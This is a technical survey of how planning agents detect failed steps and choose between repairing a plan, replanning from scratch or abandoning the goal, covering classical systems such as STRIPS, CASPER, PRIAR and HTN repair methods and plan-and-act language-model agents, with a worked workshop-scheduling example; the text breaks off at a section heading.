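# Plan repair, replanning from scratch and plan stability in classical and language-model agents

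## Plans, failed steps and the three possible responses

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and returns a plan, which is an ordered set of actions that should achieve the goal. Researchers have built planners for spacecraft, warehouses, factories and freight, and in all of these the world can change while the plan is being carried out. A machine might break down, a road might close, or somebody else might take the last free truck. If the rest of the plan will no longer achieve the goal, the agent (the person or program following the plan) can repair the plan, make a new one from scratch, or give up the goal.

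As Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues recount in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, the robot problem-solver STRIPS, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described in 1972, already had an execution monitor, PLANEX, to recognise failures. When executing part of the plan again was not an option, PLANEX sent the changed state back to STRIPS, which looked for actions leading to a point from which the robot could resume the old plan. This approach of returning to the old plan dominated research on replanning for decades.

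### States, actions and goals

In *Plan Repair*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt (2004) explain the basic terms with a trip from the Netherlands to Edinburgh. A state describes the relevant part of the world at one moment, such as where the traveller is, which trains run and what a taxi costs. An action is a step the agent can take to change the state. Its preconditions are what must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects are what it changes. For example, the preconditions of checking in for a flight are that the traveller has a reservation and is at the right desk. The effects are that the traveller has a boarding pass and no longer has the luggage. The goal is a condition on the final state, here that the traveller is in Edinburgh. A plan might begin with booking a flight, walking to the station, buying a train ticket and travelling to Schiphol Airport.

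Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, formalize the same ideas. They define a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. γ(s, a) is defined only if the preconditions of a hold in s. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and it solves the problem if the agent can apply the actions in order from s₀ and doing so leads to a goal state. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a solution is optimal if no other solution costs less.

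This classical model assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts, that every action has a single predictable outcome, and that the agent always knows the current state. It also leaves out durations and simultaneous actions. Under these assumptions a correct plan cannot fail, so a failed step is a sign that the model does not match the world. Ghallab and colleagues accept that few, if any, real environments meet all these conditions. They keep the model because it is much simpler to build and use than the alternatives, and because its errors may be tolerable where they are rare and mild.

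Their simplest procedure for carrying out a plan, Run-Plan, shows where the disagreement appears. Run-Plan observes the current state, takes the next action from the plan, checks whether it is applicable and performs it, repeating this until no actions remain. If the next action is not applicable, the procedure stops and returns "failure". The basic version does not check at the end whether the goal holds, but one extra line adds that test. Run-Plan cannot recover from a failure, so what to do next is a separate decision.

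A plan can fail for several reasons. The traveller to Edinburgh may miss the train because of a long queue at the ticket counter. Construction work may have stopped the early trains, so the plan starts from a situation that does not exist. The goal may change from Edinburgh in general to a particular address there. Other agents' actions can also remove a precondition of the plan.

When one step fails, it often breaks other steps that depend on it. An action depends on another if it needs that action's effect, a relation that planning papers call a causal link. In the Edinburgh plan, checking in depends on booking the flight, which supplies the reservation, and on the journey to Schiphol, which gets the traveller to the desk. In the theoretical paper *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) represents a plan as a graph with an arrow for each dependency. The "validation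 footprint" of a failure consists of the broken actions and every action that depends on them, directly or indirectly. The agent has to recheck all of these. The damage can't extend beyond the footprint, and it may be smaller because the agent may find another action with the same effect. For example, if a taxi reaches the airport as early as the missed train would have, the check-in and the flight don't need to change.

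### Repair, replanning from scratch and abandonment

Plan repair means fixing a broken plan while keeping parts of it. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe it as alternating between removing actions that prevent the plan from reaching its goal and adding actions needed to reach it. Replacing the train with a taxi involves both.

Replanning from scratch means solving the problem again from the current state, without using the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues call this "replanning as restart". They write the original problem as a pair ⟨I, G⟩, an initial state and a goal, which events change into a new pair ⟨I′, G′⟩. The planner then solves the new problem with no constraints from the old plan. The new plan may still resemble the old one, since many problems have only a few good solutions, but the method does not ensure this.

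Repair and replanning can both return any plan that reaches the goal from the current state. *Optimally stable plan repair* (Saetti and Scala, 2025) defines a repair problem as a planning problem together with an old plan. The repair problem has the same solutions as the planning problem, but the best solution is the one closest to the old plan rather than the one with the lowest total action cost. In the paper's example, an agent crossing a grid to fetch a key comes upon a wall that was not visible at planning time. From that square, a new route to the key takes six moves, one of them from the old plan. A route that doubles back around the wall and rejoins the old path takes eight moves, four of them from the old plan.

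Plan stability is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues introduced the term in *Plan stability* (2006), where they compared repair with replanning. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which covers repair methods for hierarchical plans, traces the word to an analogy with control theory. Researchers usually measure the difference between two plans, called the plan distance, by counting the actions that occur in only one of them.

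Papers use these terms differently. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt mention that some people call repair "replanning", and Talamadupula and colleagues use "replanning" for every kind of revision, including starting from scratch. Repair differs from replanning from scratch in that it uses the old plan to make the new one. This distinction can blur, because some repair algorithms remove a small part of the plan, try to fill the gap, and remove a larger part if they cannot. In the worst case, they remove the whole plan and build a new one from scratch.

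Abandonment means giving up the goal, at least in the form the agent was pursuing. Tewari counts three actions as abandonment: escalating to a human, breaking the goal down differently, and stopping altogether. Escalation counts because the agent no longer tries to reach the goal by its own plan, although the person who takes over may still reach it. Restarting is different because it discards the old plan but keeps the goal.

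An agent can also keep the plan as it is and retry the failed action. This helps when the cause was temporary, such as a busy booking system, but not when a traveller's train has already left.

### Plans in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The program gives the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. The model writes the next action, often a call to a tool such as a calendar or a booking system. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Some agents work one action at a time, with no plan beyond the next step. Others use a scheme called plan-and-act, in which a language model, the planner, first writes a plan of several steps as text, and an executor then turns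 the steps into actions. *Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme.

A language-model agent's plan is often a prose list, such as "book a room, order refreshments, invite people". A classical planner works from written preconditions and effects, so a program can trace the dependencies, work out what a failure affects and check whether a revised plan reaches the goal. The prose list doesn't state preconditions or effects. A human reader understands that the caterer needs to know the room, and a language model may well infer it too, but the inference can be wrong and can't be checked against the list. Kumar and colleagues give three reasons why these plans fail: the planner has incomplete knowledge of its surroundings, misjudges the preconditions of actions, or relies on conditions that change during execution. Classical planners can fail for the same reasons, but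 their preconditions are written in the model, where anyone can inspect and correct them.

Some formats fall between prose and a formal plan. In *Plan-and-Patch*, a plan has a goal, nested subgoals and steps, and each step specifies an action, its arguments and the observation the planner expects to follow. One plan from a text-based crafting game has five steps: fetch a tulip, make dye from it, fetch sand, fetch gravel, and combine the dye, sand and gravel into pink concrete powder. The agent can compare the expected observations with what happens, and the nesting shows which subgoal each step serves. The format has no separate field for dependencies, so a reader learns that the powder needs the dye from the wording of the steps and subgoals.

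A plan's format affects how well it withstands revision. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares prose plans with plans in PDDL, the standard formal language of classical planning, for agents that carry out tasks on websites. The share of the prose plans that matched human planning fell from 79.6% to 65.0% after replanning, while the figure for the PDDL plans was 84.6%. Despite this lower agreement, the agents completed more subgoals with the revised plans than with the original ones.

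Kumar and colleagues observe that plan-and-act agents commonly revise the whole plan after a failure, even though often only part of it needs to change. A model that rewrites the whole plan with the old one in its context falls between repair and replanning from scratch. It may keep most of the old steps or hardly any.

### A workshop loses its room

Suppose an agent organising a workshop has announced six actions but not yet executed any: reserve room A for Tuesday, order refreshments to room A, send invitations naming the room and the day, hire a projector for Tuesday, confirm the speaker for Tuesday, and print badges. The refreshments and the invitations depend on the reservation because both name a room that the agent must first have. The other three actions use no effect of any earlier step, so they have no dependencies in the planner's sense, even though the projector and the speaker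 are needed on the same day as the room.

The venue then withdraws room A for Tuesday. The footprint of this failure is the reservation, the refreshments and the invitations, which make up half of the plan. If the agent could get room A for Tuesday another way, such as through a different department, it could keep the refreshments and invitations unchanged. Switching to room B would require changing both, since they are for room A.

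The agent can repair the plan by moving the event to room B on Tuesday. A planner that starts from scratch finds a cheaper plan, which puts the event in room A on Wednesday.

| Announced plan | Repaired plan | New plan from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve room A for Tuesday | Reserve room B for Tuesday | Reserve room A for Wednesday |
| Order refreshments to room A | Order refreshments to room B | Order refreshments to room A |
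| Send invitations: room A, Tuesday | Send invitations: room B, Tuesday | Send invitations: room A, Wednesday |
| Hire a projector for Tuesday | Hire a projector for Tuesday | Hire a projector for Wednesday |
| Confirm the speaker for Tuesday | Confirm the speaker for Tuesday | Confirm the speaker for Wednesday |
| Print badges | Print badges | Print badges |

The repair changes only the three actions in the footprint, while the new plan changes four. The new plan keeps the order for refreshments, which specifies a room but no day, but it moves the projector and the speaker, which the loss of the room had not affected. The agent could also choose abandonment, either by cancelling the workshop or by handing the problem to the person who asked for it.

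Meanwhile the speaker has acted on the announcement and bought a ticket for Tuesday. This makes the Tuesday date a commitment, which is something in a plan that another person or agent has been told about and relies on. The agent would still seem free to start over if it checked only its record of executed actions, because it has not yet confirmed the speaker.

Does starting from the six announced actions save the agent any computation, or can fitting a new solution around an old plan be harder than solving the problem from scratch? How much extra should the organisers pay for room B to keep the event on Tuesday? The price of the Wednesday plan leaves out the speaker's ticket, because the speaker paid for it and buying it was never one of the agent's actions. How would an agent that knows only its own plan find out that the ticket exists? And does the number of changed actions, three against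 four, usefully measure how each revision affects the speaker?

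## How an agent notices that its plan is broken and plans while acting

Run-Plan, the basic procedure for carrying out a plan, checks only whether the next action is possible. A traveller who followed it would buy a train ticket and ride to Schiphol even after the airline had cancelled the flight, because neither action requires the flight. Execution monitoring means checking, while the agent acts, whether the rest of the plan can still succeed.

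### The triangle table

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) considered having their robot make a whole new plan after every step. This would have removed many problems of execution, but they judged that it would take too much effort. Instead, their monitor, PLANEX, kept the plan STRIPS had made, along with a triangle table recording the facts that each remaining part of the plan needed.

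In their example, the robot is in room R1, a box is in the next room, R2, and the goal is to have the box in R1. The two-action plan is to go through the door into R2 and then push the box back through the same door. The table below leaves out facts that never change, such as which rooms the door connects, and facts that no later step needs.

| | True at the start | Made true by action 1 | Made true by action 2 |
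|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1:** needed for action 1 (go to R2) | Robot in R1 | | |
| **Row 2:** needed for action 2 (push box to R1) | Box in R2 | Robot in R2 | |
| **Row 3:** needed for the goal | | | Box in R1 |

To check whether the robot can start from action 2, PLANEX takes the entries in row 2 and below that are in columns to the left of action 2's column. These entries are the facts that the rest of the plan needs but does not produce. Fikes and colleagues call such a block a kernel. Here kernel 1 is "robot in R1, box in R2", kernel 2 is "robot in R2, box in R2", and kernel 3 is "box in R1".

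Before each step, PLANEX tests the kernels against the robot's model of the world, starting with the last. If the last kernel is true, the robot has reached the goal and stops. Otherwise, it performs the action that belongs to the highest-numbered true kernel. When everything goes well, the robot carries out the plan in order. If the wheels slip and the robot stays in R1, kernel 1 is still the highest true kernel, so the robot tries the door again. If the robot loses the box on the way and arrives in R1 without it, the robot goes back and repeats both actions. If somebody carries the box to R1 before the robot has moved, kernel 3 is true and the robot does nothing. If somebody carries the box to a third room, R3, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS for a new plan.

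STRIPS also gave the robot some flexibility by replacing particular rooms and doors with variables wherever the plan did not depend on them. The example becomes a plan for going from any adjacent room to the room with the box and pushing the box to R1. Suppose the robot strays into R3, which has its own door to R2. No kernel in the table above is true, but the generalised version of kernel 1 is, so the robot can carry on without replanning.

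The kernels also help the robot return to its old plan when none of them is true. In *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, Fikes (1971) describes how PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal. He traces an anticipated run, not a recorded one, in which the robot has a six-action plan for pushing three boxes together. The robot's model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box that stands in the way, and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it, adds it to the model and repeats the failed action. It then discovers that the first box is already next to the second and skips the push that would have brought them together. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS finds a five-action detour that brings the third box in through another room. The robot then finishes with the last action of the original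 plan.

Each test took time because a theorem prover had to derive the facts from the model. The table reduced this time because many facts belong to several kernels. PLANEX tested each shared fact once and, if it was false, ruled out every kernel containing it. Nilsson (1985) returned to the format in *Triangle Tables* as the basis for a general robot-programming language.

### Planning and acting in one loop

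PLANEX and STRIPS were separate programs, and the planner was idle until the monitor called it. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring* (Ambros-Ingerson and Steel, 1988) describes IPEM, a system that does all three in one loop. An IPEM plan starts with a dummy action, BEGIN, whose effects are the facts currently known about the world. It ends with another, END, whose preconditions are the goals. Between them are the real actions, in a partial order, and links that record which effect supplies which precondition.

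The loop looks for flaws in this plan and fixes them. A precondition that no link supplies is a flaw, and IPEM fixes it by linking it to an action already in the plan or by adding a new one. If a fact disappears from the world description while a link from BEGIN still relies on it, IPEM cuts the link, which leaves an unsupplied precondition to fix in the same way. An action that is ready to run but has not run also counts as a flaw, which IPEM fixes by running it. In their tests, Ambros-Ingerson and Steel had IPEM fix broken links first and run actions last.

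In one example, IPEM plans with toy blocks while a baby interferes. The plan has two independent moves: block *a* goes onto block *c*, and a second block goes onto a clear target. The baby first puts something on the target, so IPEM removes the link that relied on the target being clear and chooses another clear block. Then the baby puts *a* on top of the second block, which can no longer move. Moving *a* to *c* will clear it, so IPEM links the two moves and puts the move of *a* first. The plan keeps both moves, but the second block has a new target and the moves now have a fixed order. The IPEM paper calls this ability to replan "seriously limited by its locality", since each fix deals with one flaw.

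desJardins, Durfee and colleagues (1999), in *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning*, describe the general approach. A continual planner interleaves planning with execution, takes account of uncertainty about the present and future state of the world, and replans when the situation changes or an action fails. They extend the idea to problems that several programs and human planners have to solve together.

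### Continuous repair on a comet lander

The planner on NASA's Deep Space One probe took about four hours to produce a plan for three days of operations. If such a plan fails early, the spacecraft has to operate without one until the planner produces another. In *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling*, Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) present CASPER, which they designed to keep a working plan available and change it in small steps.

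CASPER receives updates on the state of the spacecraft, such as battery level or the late end of an activity. It enters each update in the plan and projects the consequences. If the projection shows a conflict, for instance that the data buffer will overflow in two hours, a repair algorithm changes the plan to remove the conflict. The spacecraft keeps working during the repair, so the planner could alter an activity that has already begun. CASPER prevents this by locking every activity due to start within a short window, typically several seconds, and by requiring each repair to finish within that window. Chien and colleagues also recommend planning the distant future only in outline, because the planner would probably have to redo any details.

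CASPER was tested on a simulated comet lander that had to drill for samples, heat them in ovens and transmit the results over about 80 hours. Drilling times, power use and transmission rates varied at random, and each oven had a 50% chance of failing during the mission. An average run produced 18,000 updates, of which only 86 caused conflicts that the planner had to handle. The test compared CASPER with a fixed plan that ignored all feedback and a planner that started from scratch whenever an activity failed.

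| Method | Invalid commands | Science goals achieved (24 submitted) | Seconds to a corrected plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPER | 2.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 |
| Replanning from scratch | 18.0 | 13.7 | 20.1 |
| Fixed plan | 54.8 | 2.2 | 0 (no correction) |

The paper's overall table gives 6.7 goals for replanning from scratch, but the two sets of runs behind that figure achieved 16.9 and 10.6, which average 13.7. CASPER's average in one set is 24.7 goals, more than the 24 submitted. The goal counts are therefore only a rough guide, although CASPER leads in both sets. The two systems also differed in more than whether they reused the old plan. CASPER acted on predicted conflicts and let the lander continue during repairs, while the system that replanned from scratch waited for an activity to fail and then stopped all work. These differences may explain some of CASPER's lead.

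### Leaving part of the plan until later

Sometimes an agent lacks a fact it needs for planning and can get only by acting. Ambros-Ingerson and Steel give the example of planning a dinner with Sandy without knowing what food Sandy likes. Sandy's taste affects which restaurant to choose, what to wear and whether to book. A plan with a branch for every possible meal would be large and mostly useless. Picking a meal and replanning if Sandy dislikes it could damage the relationship. Their planner, IPEM, plans as far as it can without naming the meal, asks Sandy, and then works out how to get fondue after learning that Sandy likes it.

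In *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*, Brenner and Nebel (2009) make this kind of postponement part of the planning language. They introduce "assertions", abstract actions that stand for a part of the plan the agent has not yet worked out. An assertion has preconditions and effects like any other action, but the agent cannot execute it. The person who writes the planning model vouches that some sequence of real actions will achieve the effects once the preconditions hold. A precondition can require that the agent know a certain value without specifying what that value is.

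Suppose the workshop organiser doesn't know which rooms are free. Its plan could be to ask the venue and then "house the workshop", an assertion that requires knowing a free room and results in guests having somewhere to go. The agent waits for the venue's reply before planning the reservation, refreshments and invitations for a particular room, so a surprising answer can't invalidate those details.

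Because the planner treats assertions as ordinary actions, Brenner and Nebel can use a fast classical planner and avoid the much harder problem of planning for every possible answer. The method depends on the model being correct. If the venue has no free room, the agent doesn't learn that its outline is unworkable until it has started to act on it.

### FF-Replan and steps that cannot be undone

FF-Replan is the strongest case for simple replanning. Unlike the systems above, it takes no special care with the old plan or with missing information. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) built it for probabilistic planning, where an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. Most entrants in the first international competition for such planners, in 2004, used methods designed to reason about those probabilities. FF-Replan discards the probabilities and turns the problem into a classical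 one, in which every action has a certain outcome. It gives this problem to FF, a fast classical planner, follows the resulting plan until it reaches an unexpected state, and plans again from there.

The version of FF-Replan that won the 2004 competition assumed that each action would have its most likely outcome. A later version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so that FF can pick whichever outcome suits the plan. Yoon and colleagues did not enter this later version in the 2006 competition, but when they ran it on the same problems, it did better than the official winner. It had the highest success rate in five of the nine problem domains and came second in the other four.

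They attribute this success mainly to the speed of classical planners. The competition's format also helped, because the server sent the planner a state and waited for an action. The simulated world therefore did not change while FF-Replan was planning, and making a new plan used only part of an overall time limit. CASPER's lander had no such pause, and it missed opportunities to do science when it replanned from scratch.

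Both versions of FF-Replan failed most of their trials on the 2004 problems with dead ends, which are states from which the goal cannot be reached, although on one set, with exploding blocks, the later version was the only planner to succeed at all. Little and Thiébaux discussed this weakness in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning* (2007). They argued that many of the competition's problems did not really test reasoning about probability, since an agent could recover from bad luck by planning again. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if planning for the possible outcomes in advance gives an advantage over replanning.

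Suppose a driver with no spare tyre can take a short road or a long one. The short road has two stretches, each with a one-in-five chance of a puncture, and nowhere to get a spare. The long road has a spare at every stop. FF-Replan can assume that no puncture will happen, so it has no basis for choosing the long road. On the short road, the driver's chance of arriving is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If a puncture happens there, FF-Replan detects the failure immediately, but no plan can then get the driver to the destination.

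Yoon and colleagues concede that their planner doesn't try to avoid such risks and that it is easy to design problems that exploit this. They suggest using a replanner to help design future competition problems. Their results support replanning from scratch when mistakes are reversible and planning is quick compared with changes in the world, but don't show that an agent can do without foresight.

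### What monitoring misses

A monitor compares the plan with the agent's model of the world, and the model can be wrong. Fikes's guarantee that the rest of a plan will work holds only if the facts in the kernel are true of the robot's surroundings and the robot's actions have their expected effects. In his scenario, the robot corrected its model when it bumped into a box and found a door closed. IPEM can handle missing facts but relies on every fact in its world description being true. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) supplies new information to the monitor as ready-made logical statements and leaves open how a robot would obtain them.

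So a step can fail without the agent noticing. If the venue's booking system returns a confirmation but never stores the reservation, the organiser's model will still show the room as booked. Every later check will pass, and the organiser will order refreshments and invite people to a room it does not have. To catch the error, it would have to check for the reservation directly, for example by opening the venue's calendar. Language-model agents face the same problem when a tool fails without reporting an error.

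Even an accurate monitor may not detect that a working plan is no longer the best one. PLANEX can skip an action that has become unnecessary, but it doesn't look for a better way to reach the goal. CASPER's prototype starts a repair only when it finds a conflict. If drilling finishes early or the battery lasts longer than expected, the plan may have room for another experiment, but nothing prompts the planner to add one. Chien and colleagues propose using the planner's idle time to look for such improvements. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) studied changes that occur while the planner is still building the plan. Chien and colleagues describe that work as identifying which features of the world affect whether a plan is still appropriate. For the workshop, a monitor of this kind might watch the prices of rooms the organiser rejected, since a discount on one could make a better plan possible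 without invalidating any step of the current one.

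## How classical planners repair a plan

PLANEX, the monitor that worked with STRIPS, could return to an old plan but could not change the actions in it. Later repair algorithms can, and they differ in how they choose which actions to remove and in how much the planner has to record in advance.

### Repair from recorded reasons

*A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) describes PRIAR, which stores the reasons for a plan's steps along with the plan. Each reason, called a validation, records one dependency between two actions. The initial state and the goal count as actions too, much like BEGIN and END in IPEM, so PRIAR also stores a reason for every goal.

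PRIAR takes an old plan with its validations, the problem that plan solved, and a new problem. It first matches the objects in the two problems and marks what has changed in the initial state and the goal. It then checks which validations these changes affect.

Suppose the old plan puts block B on block C and then block A on B. If the new goal no longer includes A on B, the validation linking that step to the goal is unnecessary, and PRIAR removes the part of the plan that served only to put A on B. If the new goal includes A on another block, D, nothing in the plan supports it, so PRIAR adds a task to achieve it. If D is on A at the start, the plan's requirement that A be clear is no longer met, so PRIAR adds a task to clear A.

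PRIAR works on hierarchical plans. The planner splits broad tasks into smaller ones until only single actions remain, and it keeps a record of every split. PRIAR adds broad tasks during repair, and in the last step the planner splits them into actions to produce a complete plan for the new problem. When there are several ways to split a task, it chooses the one estimated to disturb the rest of the plan least. As the changes grow, less of the old plan survives, until PRIAR is in effect planning from scratch.

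For each task, PRIAR also lists the effects that the rest of the plan uses. If the list becomes empty, PRIAR can drop the whole task without examining its actions one by one. In tests with toy blocks, reusing plans reduced the computation needed for planning by up to one or two orders of magnitude.

PRIAR's repairs are only as good as its model, and it excludes actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. Kambhampati and Hendler still prefer it to the method used by Hammond's cooking planner, CHEF, which patches old plans with rules and keeps no record of dependencies. CHEF can produce a plan that is wrong even by its own knowledge of cooking, so it has to test each patched plan in a simulator. Höller, Bercher and colleagues point out in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (2020) that PRIAR expects a changed problem, not a failed action, so an agent halfway through a plan has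 to present its current state as a new initial state.

### Removing actions and adding new ones

PRIAR needs a planner that records the reasons for its choices. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt took a more general approach in *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (2005). They observed that ordinary planners were more advanced than repair systems, and looked for a simple way to turn a planner into a repair system.

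The repair template takes a partial plan, a problem and a history of what the algorithm has already tried. If the plan solves the problem, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it either removes or adds something, picks one of the resulting plans and repeats the process. The history keeps it from repeating earlier attempts. For example, a driver who finds a flat tyre before a meeting can add the actions for changing the wheel. If that would take too long, the driver can remove the drive from the plan and add a taxi ride.

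Other repair systems fit the same template. GPG, by Gerevini and Serina, cuts a broken plan into a head that can still run, a tail that can still reach the goal, and an inconsistent middle. It discards the middle, looks for actions to bridge the gap, and widens the gap if it finds none. O-Plan only adds actions, from a stock of ready-made repairs such as changing a tyre, so it can't recover from a failure that requires removing part of the plan.

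Adding actions is ordinary planning, so the new problem is choosing which actions to remove. A plan has far too many combinations of actions to try them all. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt consider removing only groups of actions at the edges of the plan. At depth 1, each candidate is a single action that either relies on the initial state or produces a goal or an effect that no other action uses. At depth 2, a candidate that relies on the initial state grows to include the actions that directly depend on it, while a candidate that produces a goal or an unused effect grows to include the actions it directly depends on. Each further level follows the dependencies one more link, and candidates that share an action merge into one.

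The algorithm removes each candidate in turn and uses the planner's heuristic, a quick estimate of the work left to do, to judge how hard the remaining plan would be to complete. Many heuristics cannot evaluate a plan with gaps, so the algorithm turns each connected piece of the remaining plan into one artificial action with the same preconditions and effects, then estimates the work needed to plan from scratch with these actions. It gives the most promising remainder to the planner. If the planner cannot complete any remainder at one depth, the algorithm goes a level deeper, until it eventually discards the whole plan.

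The workshop plan is small enough to repair by hand this way. The venue has withdrawn room A for Tuesday, and the agent has not yet executed any of the six actions.

| Depth | Actions removed | Can the planner complete the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reservation | No, the refreshments and invitations still need room A |
| 1 | Any other single action | No, the impossible reservation is still there |
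| 2 | Reservation, refreshments and invitations | Yes, with three new actions for room B |
| 2 | Projector, speaker or badges | No, the impossible reservation is still there |

At depth 2, the reservation's candidate includes the refreshments and the invitations, which depend on it. The candidates that start from the refreshments and the invitations both include the reservation, so all three merge into one group, which is the same as the footprint of the failure. The planner keeps the projector, the speaker and the badges, and adds a reservation, a refreshments order and invitations for room B. It could also use room A on Wednesday, but that would take five new actions, including a second projector hire and a second confirmation for the speaker. A heuristic that favours less remaining work therefore leads to room B.

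If room B were taken as well, the planner might return those five actions. The projector hire and the speaker's confirmation for Tuesday would then stay in the plan, although they no longer served any purpose. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt found the same kind of waste in their tests. In one example, a robot's plan takes a ball from room A to room B, and then the goal changes to room C. Keeping the old actions and carrying the ball on from B requires three new actions, which makes a six-action plan. Removing the old actions first would give a four-action plan, but all four actions would be new, so the heuristic selects the longer plan.

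They built the method into an existing planner, VHPOP, and ran it on more than 250 repair problems involving robots, freight and rockets. It was faster than planning from scratch with VHPOP in all but a few cases. On average, it took about a quarter as long as GPG on one set of freight problems but twice as long on the rocket problems. The heuristic can also lead to bad choices. On one freight problem, the planner backtracked 228 times when repairing the old plan but only 45 times when planning from scratch.

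### Local search from the old plan

Local search starts from a complete plan that may have flaws and changes it a little at a time. A typical change adds an action that supplies a missing precondition, or removes the action that needed it. An old plan is a natural starting point because most of it usually still works. LPG-adapt, the repair system in the 2006 comparison by Fox and colleagues, uses local search.

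To repair a plan, LPG takes the old plan and a changed initial state or goal as input. The original system could respond only to changes that occurred before execution began. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) calls the system LPG-repair and extends it to failures in the middle of a plan. For example, if something goes wrong just before the fifth action, LPG receives the state at that moment as the initial state and the actions from the fifth onwards as the old plan.

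In their tests, repair was clearly faster than replanning on Openstacks, where a factory fills orders for combinations of products. On problems with planetary rovers, LPG took about 0.02 seconds for most problems with or without the old plan, and the results for satellites were much the same. These problems were too easy for repair to save any noticeable time. A local search also can't prove that a plan is beyond repair, so an agent whose search has found nothing doesn't know whether to wait longer or give up.

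SPA, an older system by Hanks and Weld, searches around the old plan more systematically. It keeps a queue of partial plans, each marked for adding or removing planning decisions. To process a plan marked for removing decisions, SPA undoes one of them. It then returns the smaller plan to the queue for further removals and queues the other ways of extending that plan for additions. SPA therefore works outwards from the old plan and never visits the same plan twice.

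### Replacing part of a hierarchical plan

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning offers another way to decide how much of a plan to remove during repair. The model contains methods, each of which describes one way to split a task into subtasks and the conditions for using it. The finished plan is a tree, with the original tasks at the top and the actions at the bottom.

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* gives the example of a journey divided into three tasks: getting to the airport, taking a flight and getting to the hotel. The airline cancels the flight after the traveller has taken a taxi to the airport, checked in a bag and ordered a meal. Repair starts with the smallest task that contains the failure, taking the flight, and replaces the steps planned for it. The traveller books another flight and rechecks the bag. But the only flights left arrive after the last train to the hotel,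 so the task of getting to the hotel will also fail. Repair replaces the steps for that task too, perhaps with a taxi ride.

If there were no flights left, no way of splitting the flight task would work. The planner would then move up to the task above it, the whole journey, and try another method, such as going by rail. If that failed too, there would be no higher task to try, and the plan could not be repaired.

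IPyHOPPER, which Zaidins, Roberts and Nau describe in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* (2023), replaces one split and then simulates the rest of the plan from the new state to find later failures. If an action fails, IPyHOPPER repairs that action's parent task in the same way and continues. In the paper's example, the seventh of twelve actions fails. IPyHOPPER replaces it with two new actions and finds by simulation that the next three actions will still work. The eleventh action needed an effect of the seventh, so IPyHOPPER also replaces the split that contains the eleventh. Its predecessor, IPyHOP, would have discarded everything after the failure.

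Simulation suits IPyHOPPER because its actions and methods are ordinary Python functions, without written preconditions or effects that a program could use to work out the dependencies. In three test domains, IPyHOPPER used 34% to 41% less processor time than IPyHOP, but on problems with a robot submarine, its plans had a higher execution cost than IPyHOP's. Zaidins and colleagues suggest this may be because the submarine is allowed to skip most of its tasks.

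Goldman and colleagues' SHOPFixer doesn't need a simulation. While building a plan, its planner, SHOP3, records which action established each fact that a later action or method relies on. When a disturbance makes a fact false, SHOPFixer finds the first part of the plan that needed it. It then backjumps to the point in the search where the planner split the parent task, updates the state and lets the planner continue from there. IPyHOPPER instead uses chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice first even if that choice had nothing to do with the failure.

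SHOPFixer never misses a broken step, but it sometimes repairs one that isn't broken. Suppose a step requires an employee at a monitoring station, and two are there. SHOPFixer records only one of them as the reason the step can go ahead. If that employee leaves, it starts a repair even though the other is still there. The resulting plan is still correct, but the repair involves some unnecessary work. SHOPFixer also keeps less of the old plan than it could, because when it repairs a task, it loses the existing decompositions of later subtasks under the same parent, and the planner has to work them out again.

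### Rewriting the planning problem

In classical planning, an agent can always forget how it reached the current state and plan from there, but in HTN planning this can go wrong. Höller and colleagues give the example of a city that charges a toll for every stretch of road a car uses in the centre. The methods add one payment to the plan for each stretch, and the driver makes the payments on leaving the area. One driver plans a route with three stretches and three payments, but after the first stretch, the next road is closed. A planner that starts from scratch finds a detour with three more stretches and adds three payments, so the driver uses four stretches and pays for only three.

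The new plan therefore has to account for the actions the driver has already carried out. Other systems do this with special repair algorithms. Höller and colleagues instead change the planning problem so that any ordinary HTN planner can do it. They add a counter and a copy of each executed action to the model. The first copy can be used only when the counter is 0 and raises it to 1, the second can be used only when it is 1 and raises it to 2, and so on. The last copy also applies the unexpected change, here the closed road. Every ordinary action and the goal require the counter to be at its final value.

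Any solution must begin with the executed actions, in the order they were executed. New methods let the planner use a copy of an executed action wherever the model allowed the original. In the driver example, the planner returns a plan with the two moves already made, the three stretches of the detour and four payments. The driver carries out the part after the copies.

The method makes the planner derive the whole plan again, including the part already executed. It also has no test for whether the plan needs repair, so the planner has to solve a new problem after every disturbance. Nothing in the new problem favors keeping the unexecuted part of the old plan. Höller and colleagues call their method a mixture of replanning and repair. In this report's terms, it is closer to replanning from scratch, because the only part of the old plan it keeps is the part already executed.

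### What counts as a repair

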